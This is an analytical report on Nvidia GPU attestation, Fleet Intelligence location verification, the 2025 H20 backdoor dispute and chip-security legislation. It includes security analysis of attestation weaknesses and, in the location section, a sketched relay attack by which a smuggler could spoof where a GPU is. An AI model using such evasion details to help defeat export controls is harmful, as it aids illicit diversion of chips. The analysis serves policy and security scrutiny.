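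An auditor would need the firmware's source code to look for the hidden function, but Nvidia supplies only compiled binaries. A skilled researcher can reverse-engineer some of a binary's logic, but this is slow and error-prone.

Even the word "driver" in Nvidia's manifests can mislead. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported compiling and loading a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver and expecting attestation to fail, but it passed. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. Detecting a modified driver requires separate attestation of the host computer.

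The GPU's report covers the firmware, whose source is closed, but not the kernel driver, which is the part of the system whose source anyone can read. An auditor could therefore study all the driver code without learning anything about the fingerprinted files.

The same user asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply didn't answer that question. If nobody outside Nvidia can reproduce them, an outsider can't confirm that a reference value belongs to a particular firmware file, let alone that the file is harmless.

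### Checking a report without Nvidia's service

Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a set-up in which the customer's own machine collects the evidence and compares the measurements with reference values. The machine still contacts Nvidia to get those values and to check whether any certificates have been revoked.

Nvidia discourages customers from using its older local verifier as a standalone tool in production and directs them to the newer toolkit, which can also check a GPU locally with a single command. It labels the NRAS route as more secure in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. One argument for that label is that someone who controls the customer's machine could tamper with a verifier running there. But a government that distrusts Nvidia would see NRAS as one more Nvidia component to trust, and could instead run the public verifier on its own separate computer.

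The reference values can also come from the user's own disk, which the configuration guide for Nvidia's toolkit lists as an alternative to the online store. A page on the IETF's wiki shows someone fetching the manifest for a network card's firmware with an ordinary web request, so the Malaysian data centre could presumably download the manifests for its GPUs in advance. Revoked certificates are harder to handle offline, because a saved answer doesn't include certificates Nvidia has revoked since. It is unclear whether Nvidia supports a fully offline check.

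Several other companies offer ways to check Nvidia GPUs, some of which rely on NRAS more than others. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains how to check a GPU locally with a tool from Google's public repository. Intel's attestation service verifies the evidence from an Intel processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. Confident Security, which runs AI models privately for customers, wrote its own open-source library and announced it in *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing Attestation*. That library also relies on NRAS to verify the evidence.

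With a local check, the customer no longer has to trust Nvidia's server to compare the values correctly. She still has to trust Nvidia on four points:

- It has kept its certificate-signing keys safe.
- Each identity key exists in one genuine chip and nowhere else.
- The circuits and permanent code inside the GPU measure the firmware accurately.
- The firmware behind the reference values does only what Nvidia intends the customer to accept.

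Nvidia also collects the IP address of anyone who uses its online services, along with information that uniquely identifies the GPU, and promises to delete both when it no longer needs them. A data centre that stored manifests would have to contact Nvidia less often. An export-control office might prefer frequent contact, because an IP address roughly indicates where a GPU is, though it is easily disguised.

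Under Nvidia's January 2025 terms, customers may use the free services only for internal testing, development and research. They need Nvidia's written approval to use the output to develop competing products. The terms don't make clear whether an independent verifier for governments would count as a competing product.

### What researchers had to reconstruct

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied how confidential computing on the H100 works internally. They pieced this together from Nvidia's patents, presentations, forum posts and published code, because no full public specification existed. By their account, the kernel driver was the only open-source component of the system itself. They added code to the driver to record what it sent to the GPU and what came back, then compared the recordings with the contents of the computer's memory.

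One experiment tested how much of the GPU a hostile cloud operator could still see in confidential mode. The host computer controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in each mode. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and all but 1,042 of the rest returned error codes.

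This is good evidence that Nvidia's protection hides most registers. But Gu and colleagues could not tell what the 1,042 exposed locations did, because Nvidia does not publish the register specifications. They asked Nvidia what these registers were for and why they had to stay accessible.

They also looked at six paths that carry data between the host and the GPU. On the path for management commands, they decoded 1,588 types of command with the help of Nvidia's development kit. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. An attacker on the host could follow the progress of commands and might make the GPU repeat or skip one by changing the counters that show which command comes next. On another path, larger transfers took measurably longer, so timing could reveal their size.

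The listed weaknesses concern this traffic and do not include a way to forge an attestation report. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team and recommended that Nvidia encrypt more of the surrounding information and disguise the timing.

Gu and colleagues learned least about CUDA, the Nvidia software that AI programs use to run calculations on the GPU. The relevant code is closed, and its work can't be observed from the kernel driver. They could see it fetching encryption keys but not how it used them. They marked both the secrecy and the integrity of this path as unknown and offered what they called reasoned speculation about its design. This gap is large because CUDA handles the model weights, the training data and the program itself.

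Nvidia's public sources also differed on which part of the GPU signs the attestation report. Its patents say that SEC2, a security processor on the chip, signs it. A presentation suggested that another processor, the FSP, does. On the developer forum, in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, someone whom Gu and colleagues identify as an Nvidia engineer wrote that a section of the GPU's management processor signs it. The difference is harmless to a customer, who has to trust all three processors anyway, but it matters more to an auditor, who would need to know which processor's firmware to read.

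Some of these gaps have narrowed. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little was public about the FSP, but the kernel documentation now describes its messages in detail to help programmers understand the code of an open-source driver. The two accounts still differ on SEC2's role. According to the documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting up Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) or Blackwell GPUs (the next generation). Gu and colleagues concluded from studying Nvidia's own driver that SEC2 can start the management processor on Blackwell.

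Gu and colleagues also could not test several H100s together, because Nvidia's software then allowed only one in each protected virtual machine. This limits the study's relevance to large training runs. Nvidia's public repository now includes a verifier for protected multi-GPU systems, but NVLink traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted in that mode.

CENSUS tested the system from the customer's side, running the attestation steps for an Intel processor and an H100 together. The main steps worked as expected, but CENSUS objected that some of the firmware at the base of the system was opaque and nobody could verify it independently, and that the signing arrangements concentrated trust in the vendors. Gu and colleagues reached a similar judgement about the GPU, writing that Nvidia's closed system and lack of public specifications hinder full verification.

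Both studies assume that an attacker may have access to the machine, but Nvidia's design is not meant to stop someone who opens the GPU's package and probes the connections inside. Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential-computing systems.

### The reasons Nvidia gives

Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes attestation for the trays that connect the GPUs in a GB200 rack. It names the protocol and the algorithms for each component, and shows how to request a signed report. Its diagrams are not hardware schematics, according to Nvidia. The company rarely explains why it withholds a detail, but here it says it left out some details of how the parts connect "for clarity and simplicity".

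Nvidia's stated reason for omitting the wiring is about presentation. Customers don't need it to collect a report, so leaving it out of a user guide makes sense. The wiring would also help an attacker tap the connection between a security chip and its flash memory, but Nvidia does not mention that concern.

The guide contains enough detail for an outsider to find a possible weakness. One of the tray's interfaces lets the verifier omit the nonce, in which case the tray's management controller generates one. The verifier then cannot be sure that the report is fresh, because a dishonest controller could return an old report with its old nonce. The verifier can avoid this problem by sending its own nonce.

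On the forum, a user asked how SEC2 works with the GPU's copy engines, which move and encrypt data. The person who replied in *About CE and SEC2* said that these were internal names for parts of the chip and that "we do not document these further". They gave no reason, but offered to try to get more added to the documentation if the user needed it. Trade secrets, security by obscurity and the effort of writing documentation could each explain the gaps, but Nvidia's statements don't settle which matters most.

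### AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel have published source code for some of their confidential computing firmware. In 2023 AMD released code for the firmware that runs SEV, its system for isolating virtual machines on server processors. Intel publishes the source of the module that runs its equivalent, TDX. This code is for ordinary server processors, not AI accelerators, and the chips' circuit designs remain unpublished. But a Malaysian official worried about a hidden function could hire someone to search the code for it, something they could not do with the H100's firmware.

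Outsiders have studied both systems closely. Gu and colleagues cite Google's security reviews of AMD's security processor in 2022 and of TDX in 2023, along with about ten later papers on attacks against such systems. Many of the attacks exploit how the hardware behaves, which an attacker can observe without source code, and researchers have had longer to study AMD's system than Nvidia's. The attacks therefore don't show that publishing the code made the processors weaker.

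Intel's key arrangements are also better documented, so customers know what kind of power Intel has kept. According to CENSUS, Intel fuses two secret keys into each processor and keeps a copy of only one, in a secure device of its own. CENSUS warned that Intel could use its position to re-sign attestation keys, and advised customers to check the measurements themselves rather than rely only on the verdict.

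CENSUS also tried to calculate some of the expected measurements for a TDX virtual machine in advance. It built a system image from a public version of Ubuntu, worked out what the processor should report, and compared this with the real report. One measurement matched exactly, but another was too complex to calculate. CENSUS could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's start-up firmware with a Google tool, although part of that firmware's source code was still closed. For the H100's firmware, customers have to take the expected values from Nvidia.

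## What has Nvidia opened and kept closed in Fleet Intelligence?

Nvidia publishes the source code for the Fleet Intelligence program that customers install on their servers, but not the code for the online service that receives its data. Nvidia now also presents the tool as a way to verify where GPUs are, but its public documentation doesn't explain how the tool would do this.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

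In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in, and had demonstrated it privately. TRT World, which relayed the story, described an optional update that would use the GPU's confidential-computing features. The software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia ran, much like the timing method Brass and Aarne had recommended in 2024. Nvidia expected to start with its Blackwell GPUs and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

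In its own announcement that month, Nvidia described an opt-in maintenance service that would help data centres spot power spikes, overheating and failing parts. It promised that the client program would be open source, and wrote that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It mentioned location only as a way to group machines on a dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a GPU.

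Nvidia (2026) had published the code for an early version of the client program under the Apache 2.0 licence by 3 March. The finished product went on general release on 11 May, free to anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

The service was voluntary until the autumn. Bloomberg reported on 6 November that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia now had to enrol, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that companies would agree because official partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia said the service already covered over 100,000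 data-centre GPUs.

100,000 GPUs is about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. But Nvidia has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone, and it didn't say how many of the 100,000 were outside the US. TecnoAndroid reported that Nvidia had given neither a start date for the new rule nor the method for checking locations in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed penalties for companies that don't comply.

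### The open program and what it depends on

Suppose that the Malaysian data centre belongs to one of these companies and has to enrol. The process would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website, installs the client program (the "agent") on each server, and gives it a label for the server's location.
2. The agent reads each GPU's temperature, power use, clock speed and errors, along with data about the server and its network.
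3. If the GPU supports it, the agent also collects signed attestation evidence.
4. The agent sends everything to Nvidia's service, which forwards the evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, NRAS, and gets back a pass or a fail. This happens daily or on demand.
5. The administrator sees the results on a dashboard and can download an inventory of the GPUs.

Nvidia wrote that it was releasing the agent's code "for auditability", and that customers could check what the agent collects by reading the source or by saving a sample of the output on their own machine. This is useful to a Malaysian company that worries about what an American firm might learn about its business. The Malaysian company can also verify Nvidia's claim that the agent only reads data.

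Publishing the agent's source code probably doesn't help smugglers much. An administrator who controls a server could send the service false temperatures even if the code were private. The attestation evidence is harder to fake because the GPU signs it with a key that the agent can't access.

The agent doesn't work alone, however. Nvidia's installation guide lists three packages that it requires:

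- *datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary* is part of Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), Nvidia's tool for reading the state of its GPUs.
- *nvattest* is the command-line version of Nvidia's attestation toolkit.
- *corelib* supplies the toolkit with evidence from the GPU.

In its launch post, Nvidia had called DCGM one of its "open source solutions". Both descriptions could be accurate if Nvidia publishes the main part of DCGM and keeps some add-ons closed, as the package's name suggests. But a customer can't audit everything that runs on the server by reading the agent's code, because at least one required package appears to be closed. The installation guide also doesn't say whether the source of *corelib* is public.

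Nvidia publishes a second program, also under Apache 2.0, that lets customers retrieve their data from the service. Its repository includes a formal description of the requests the service accepts. An engineer could use the description to write a compatible client, but it doesn't show what the service does with the data before it responds.

| Part | What is public | What is closed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
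| Agent on the server | Source code, Apache 2.0 | No closed parts identified in the agent itself |
| DCGM | Nvidia calls it open source | The required package has "proprietary" in its name |
| Attestation toolkit | Source code, mostly Apache 2.0 | Whether *corelib* is open |
| Program for retrieving data | Source code, Apache 2.0 | No closed parts identified |
| Fleet Intelligence service | User guides, description of its interface | Source code, including any location calculation |
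| NRAS | Instructions and result format | Source code |

The agent reaches layer 5 on the six-layer scale because anyone can read and change its source. The service reaches layer 4 only for its interface. Nvidia gives no reason in its announcements for keeping the rest of the service closed.

### Only newer GPUs can prove their identity

The agent can monitor more GPU generations than it can attest. At general release, Fleet Intelligence supported Hopper, Blackwell and the newest generation, Vera Rubin, but attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Version 1.3.0 of the agent added support for two older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, according to Nvidia's *Releases*, but the installation guide still lists attestation only for Blackwell and newer GPUs.

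An H100 in the Malaysian data centre would appear on the dashboard without a signed proof of its identity, because it is a Hopper GPU. The chip has suitable keys, but NRAS checks it for customers who use confidential computing, whereas Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs that are not running in that mode. That choice makes sense for export control, because an owner can switch confidential mode off. The finished product differs slightly from the December 2025 reports, which said that the location feature would rely on confidential-computing functions. The product uses the same keys and attestation technology, but doesn't need confidential mode.

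The gap in coverage matters because smugglers have dealt in the older chips. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a research non-profit, that examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs moving through regional trade routes. These are Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips. Fleet Intelligence can't attest any of them, so it has to rely on what the owner's server reports. Most of that period came before Blackwell shipped in large numbers, so newer smuggling may involve more chips that can attest.

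Where attestation does work, it could expose replica servers, because a replica has no key from Nvidia and couldn't produce valid evidence. Exame describes a March 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used replicas to deceive inspectors. About $510 million worth of equipment had allegedly gone to China within a few weeks in 2025. Nvidia says it will continue its own visits to customers' sites, where an inspector could ask for a fresh attestation from each GPU.

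A smuggler could also remove the agent with one command. The GPU would keep working, since Fleet Intelligence has no equivalent of the licences that Petrie proposed. Nvidia would notice only that a GPU had stopped reporting, and would have to find out whether it had been stolen, broken or sold. Its main leverage would be commercial, such as refusing to supply the customer again.

### Does the public code show how location is estimated?

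The code's published documentation contains no sign of a location estimate. Nvidia's *machineinfo* (2026) lists what the agent gathers about a server: software versions, the server's name and identifiers, and details of its processor, memory, GPUs, disks and network cards. It lists no field for a country, coordinates or a communication delay. Nvidia's *attestation* (2026) lists the contents of the evidence, such as the GPU's certificate, firmware version and nonce. It includes a timestamp for when the nonce was last refreshed, but no measurement of how long the GPU took to reply.

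Two things in the documentation relate to location, but neither is strong evidence of where a GPU is. One is a label that the administrator gives the agent, which Nvidia calls a *compute zone*. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that a zone groups machines in similar places, such as a data centre, state or country. Administrators originally assigned zones on the dashboard, but according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the agent now passes the zone to the service. Either way, the customer chooses the label, so a smuggler could enter "Malaysia" for a server in Shenzhen. Version 1.3.0 of the agent validates the label, but the release notes don't describe the test, which may only check the format.

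The other is a function that takes the server's public IP address and looks up its provider, presumably the cloud or hosting company. The smuggler could disguise the address by routing the server's traffic through Malaysia.

None of this rules out the timing method that Reuters described. The closed service on Nvidia's server could time the exchange itself. The agent would only have to pass the messages on, so its code might look no different from ordinary attestation code.

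An ordinary attestation request would be difficult to time precisely, though, because the GPU has to gather its measurements and sign them before it replies. If about 133 milliseconds of the delay is unexplained, the GPU could be anywhere on Earth. Nvidia would need either a faster kind of reply or a good estimate of how long each GPU takes to prepare its reply.

The agent could also measure the delay itself. The documentation lists only the functions that other programs may call, so a timing routine could be among the internal ones. It could also be in GPUd, the existing monitoring program on which Nvidia built the agent. The documentation describes version 1.2.1, from April 2026, so Nvidia could have added a location check in a later version, before it announced the new requirement in November.

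A third possibility is that the released product doesn't estimate location from delays, and that an audit would use the customer's labels, IP addresses and site visits. This is consistent with Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence in November as a tool that "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office. The customer is the party BIS would have reason to distrust. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

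The public documentation therefore doesn't settle whether the released product uses timing. If it does, the final calculation probably takes place in the closed service, because Nvidia runs the servers at the other end. Someone who read the full source of the agent and GPUd could find out whether they measure delays, but not how the service uses those delays to determine the country or how often the result is wrong.

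The missing details affect security as well as accuracy. If the agent answers the timing test and the GPU signs its attestation evidence separately, a smuggler could pass both checks without extracting any keys. A cheap server left in Malaysia would answer the timing test quickly and forward the attestation requests to a GPU in China. The attack fails if the GPU itself must sign the timed reply, because the round trip to China would lengthen the delay. Publishing an outline of the protocol would let outsiders see which design Nvidia chose without revealing any keys or chip layouts.

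Records that customers supply for an audit could be incomplete or altered. In version 1.1 of the service, customers can set how long it keeps their data, with a default of 365 days, and can download the inventory as a CSV file, which anyone can edit. BIS would presumably want the records directly from Nvidia. Nvidia hasn't said whether customers under the new requirement can still shorten the retention period.

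### What Nvidia and its trade association said about feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips. The association called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November. Foster recalled that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology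 Review asked it to confirm his account.

Foster is the only source for these conversations, and he wants his bill to pass. But he has the background to understand a technical answer. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he is a former particle physicist who has designed several computer chips. Before introducing the bill, he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. His account also fits with the fact that Nvidia had already been demonstrating a location feature in private in 2025.

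MIT Technology Review wrote that the private acknowledgement went further than any of Nvidia's public statements. The difference may be fairly small, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which argues for location checks, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The Fund adds that working prototypes already exist on the H100, one of the GPUs that Fleet Intelligence can't attest. Still, Nvidia could think the feature is feasible to develop without agreeing that it could meet a legal requirement for every chip it exports.

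Because of the same distinction, Foster and the trade association could both have been right. The bill's toughest option would make a GPU signal its location whenever it comes online. Nvidia might be able to do that on its latest chips, while other members of the association could not, or not on older products. The description "untested" was also partly fair, because Nvidia had published no results on its method's accuracy. But Nvidia could have supplied such results, and it had a working demonstration at least three months before the association's statement. No public evidence shows whether Nvidia helped write the statement.

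Nvidia has changed how it describes the tool's purpose. In late 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to MIT Technology Review. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent chip smuggling, as TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını* reports. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. In his opening statement, as TRT Haber recounts it, he did not explain how the tool would find a smuggled GPU.

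Huang was under heavy pressure to show that Nvidia was acting against chip smuggling. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that senators from both parties accused him of endangering national security, and that he said he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. About a month earlier, he had defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected smuggling, by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told the senators he hadn't believed the company was diverting chips, but recent press reports had raised new questions and he wanted a thorough investigation.

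## How have governments and companies used the published work?

Other researchers have clearly used the open reports on chip governance, because they cite them. Governments have proposed or attacked very similar ideas, but it is much harder to show that those ideas came from the reports. The best-known dispute began in July 2025, when China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether someone abroad could track its chips and switch them off.

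### The summons over the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Nelika (2025), in *NVIDIA's H20 Chips and China*, recounts that the US government blocked its export in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device.

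According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said it summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The CAC didn't name the lawmakers or experts, or cite any report. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, covered the summons alongside a bill that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May to require location checks on AI chips.

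The experts may be Foster and several independent experts, who in May had told Reuters much the same about tracking. The reference may instead be to CNAS, which had written in January 2024 that chips already being sold had many of the features its policies needed. Both are guesses, and neither source shows that Nvidia had built a remote shutdown.

Under Chinese law a summons is not normally a penalty. The maximum fine for leaving a security flaw uncorrected is 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, according to Geopolitechs. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. When Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop using its products. The CAC asked Nvidia for supporting documents, but little is publicly known about what the two sides discussed.

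An Nvidia spokesperson replied the same day, telling AP that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (AP story in Fortune, 2025). A day later, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded with an opinion piece entitled "How can we trust you, Nvidia", which demanded convincing proof (Jiang, 2025). According to Nelika, the piece referred to recent cyber incidents around the world and to foreign companies' duties under Chinese law.

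On the weekend of 9 and 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to state television, published a more technical article. According to Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China*, the article claimed that someone could make the H20 shut down under certain physical conditions, alter the firmware that starts it, or hide vulnerabilities in updates to CUDA. The account also complained that the chip used too much energy and was too weak to train the largest models. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy such a chip, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

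According to Tech Edition's *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025), Yuyuan Tantian also pointed to the American bill and to a US surveillance initiative from 1992, probably the Clipper chip. None of these English accounts mentions CNAS or another think tank, though the Chinese article may cite one. The article's claim about firmware resembles the licensing scheme Petrie published in 2024, in which new firmware halts a chip that has no valid licence, but any engineer who knows how chips start up could have thought of it.

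### What CNAS had proposed

The CNAS report supports some of China's fears but not the claim about the H20. CNAS wrote that on-chip governance does not require secret monitoring of users or insecure back doors, and that users could prove claims about their work without handing over sensitive data. It added that governments would need a way to track who owns data-centre AI chips.

The operating licence CNAS proposed is closer to what the CAC described, since a regulator could stop renewing it if the chips' owner had broken an export agreement or refused a legally required check. The owner would know about the licence, so it would not be a backdoor in the usual sense. But a Chinese company could reasonably call it remote shutdown, because an American authority would decide whether its chips kept working.

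Two other passages could worry a Chinese buyer more. CNAS suggested that Washington might relax its licensing policy for lower-risk customers in China if chip firms added the security features, so chips sold to China could carry them. It also wrote that governments could mandate the mechanisms without using them immediately. A later US government could therefore activate a dormant control in a chip the buyer already owned.

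These were plans for future chips, and CNAS thought existing chips still lacked some of the necessary parts. The CAC claimed much more than that when it called the technology "mature".

### Nvidia's denial

On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer, in which he wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Sun, 2025). He said the idea of remotely disabling GPUs without their users' knowledge or consent came from "some pundits and policymakers", whom he did not name. That description doesn't fit CNAS's licence very well, since CNAS wanted users to know about the controls.

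Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. He argued that building in a backdoor would itself create a weakness for attackers to exploit. O'Gara and colleagues had used the same example in May but drew a different lesson, that people would be more likely to trust a mechanism if its design was open.

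Schneider and Zhang suggest that Chinese security officials wanted to push Nvidia into fighting bills in Washington, and they cite Reber's post as an example of the company doing so. If they are right, the post suited both the officials and Nvidia, which could use it to reassure Chinese customers and argue against American regulation at the same time.

Customers couldn't check Nvidia's denial because the company doesn't publish the source code of its GPU firmware. Some Chinese commentators treated this as grounds for suspicion. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that Nvidia's chips could hide a backdoor because they have private areas of encrypted data. An open review of the firmware would have given Chinese engineers more evidence than Nvidia's word, although someone could still tamper with a chip in the factory.

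Nelika thinks a deliberate backdoor is unlikely, partly because Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales and a scandal would have threatened that income. This seems like fairly weak evidence, because an intelligence agency might value access more than the money. Nelika argues more convincingly that an attacker who finds an accidental flaw can use it like a backdoor, and that no company can honestly promise its chips have no undiscovered flaws.

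### Would the suspicion have arisen anyway?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) probably would have questioned Nvidia about its chips in July 2025 even without the published research. It had failed Micron in a security review more than seven months before CNAS and RAND published their reports. Earlier in July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security had warned the public that foreign chips might contain backdoors and recommended domestic chips for sensitive posts. American politicians were also asking for chips to be tracked, including in a bill that May. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the Department of Commerce and other agencies to explore location features on advanced chips, as Geopolitechs reported.

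Chinese officials also had economic and diplomatic reasons to criticise the H20. Schneider and Zhang argue that industry ministries wanted to raise demand for Huawei's chips and perhaps push Nvidia to lower its prices. Diplomats may not have wanted the H20's return to look like an American concession, because China would then owe something for it.

Then, in mid-August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers. Reuters' *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* (2025) reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, attributed this to the "instincts of a surveillance empire". The trackers were unrelated to on-chip governance, but they gave state media an actual case of covert tracking, which is more damaging than a think tank's proposal. The secret tracking seems to have reduced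 trust in the United States more than the open reports did.

The dispute had commercial consequences. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to various firms discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government work. Later that month, Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. It would be hard to attribute any particular share of Nvidia's loss to CNAS, which the CAC's statement doesn't name. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore had no official citation to answer, and it is unclear whether they ever commented on the dispute.

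The reports could still have contributed indirectly if American lawmakers had taken their proposals from them.

### The Chip Security Act

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 9 May 2025, and Bill Huizenga introduced a House version on 15 May, with Foster among its sponsors. The bill would give the Department of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on export-controlled chips. Companies would have to report suspected diversions. The bill also calls for an assessment of ways to stop unauthorised use, and critics feared this assessment could lead to a kill switch.

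The sponsors don't mention CNAS, RAND or IAPS in their statements in press coverage. Cotton's office described the aim as keeping advanced American chips away from adversaries. Foster vouched for the technology himself, as "Congress's chip designer, AI programmer and PhD physicist". It is unclear whether committee papers cite the research.

The bill's contents also leave it unclear whether the published research influenced it. IAPS had recommended location checks, and by one of its estimates a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, close to the bill's 180-day deadline. But 180 days is a common deadline in American legislation. The bill also departs from CNAS's advice on procedure. CNAS wanted an executive order to set up a working group led by NIST, and a staged rollout with incentives for chip firms. The AI Action Plan is closer to that approach than the bill is, because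 it called for agencies to explore location checks with industry.

Published designs made it easier to judge objections to the bill. Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist in Washington, told Asia Times that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale and would need vast infrastructure. The method Brass and Aarne published checks chips only occasionally, and IAPS expected it to need no more than 500 new servers. Hoefer's claim may be true of continuous tracking, but it doesn't seem to apply to this method.

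He also argued that any tracking system would become a target for hackers, regardless of the number of servers. A CGTN commentary on 15 August made much the same point, attributing it to unnamed cybersecurity analysts (CGTN, 2025). Chinese state media therefore got arguments against the bill, as well as grounds for suspicion, from an open American debate.

According to Asia Times, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that tracking AI servers weighing several tons should not be difficult, but that finding the chips after they were sold was impossible. Nvidia was privately demonstrating location software before the end of that year.

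Newsroom America reported that, as of 12 November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether they had done so by early December.

Foster said in the same interview that he planned a stricter bill for the new year. Owners would need licences to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This is much closer to the proposals by CNAS and Petrie than location checks are. However, the report of the interview does not include where he got the idea, and software licences have worked in a similar way for decades.

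### How an outsider criticised flexHEG

Researchers' use of the published work is easier to trace than that of governments and companies. Petrie built on work from CNAS and RAND in his 2024 licensing paper, and Tee and Happel worked on a weakness in location checks that rely on keys. There seems to be no published case in which an outsider criticized a proposal and a later revision credited the critic. FlexHEG comes closest, although its main revision preceded the criticism.

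Petrie and colleagues made that revision in April 2025, widening the definition because parts of Dalrymple's original concept seemed infeasible. They published both versions, so readers can see what changed, but they did not credit an outside critic when they explained the change.

A year later, Ansari objected that the architecture had a single point of failure and that its guarantee processor would have to handle everything going in and out of the AI chip. He wrote that no published work had addressed how much handling this traffic would reduce performance.

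Part II of the flexHEG report partly answers both objections. The three processors that Petrie and Aarne had suggested would help if one was faulty or had a backdoor, but they wouldn't help much if an attacker broke into an enclosure that held all three. Ansari's first objection therefore still largely stands.

Petrie and Aarne had already estimated how much encrypting the traffic between chips would reduce performance, so Ansari's claim about the published literature was too broad. But the processor also checks each message, which might delay it, and small delays could add up to a lot of lost time when thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Measuring this would require building the interlock.

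Ansari suggested combining designs. Regulators could adapt the performance counters on today's chips for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance. He also thought the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than a tamper-proof chip. This fits the wider definition of flexHEG better than the original one. The flexHEG researchers do not appear to have produced a revised design since.

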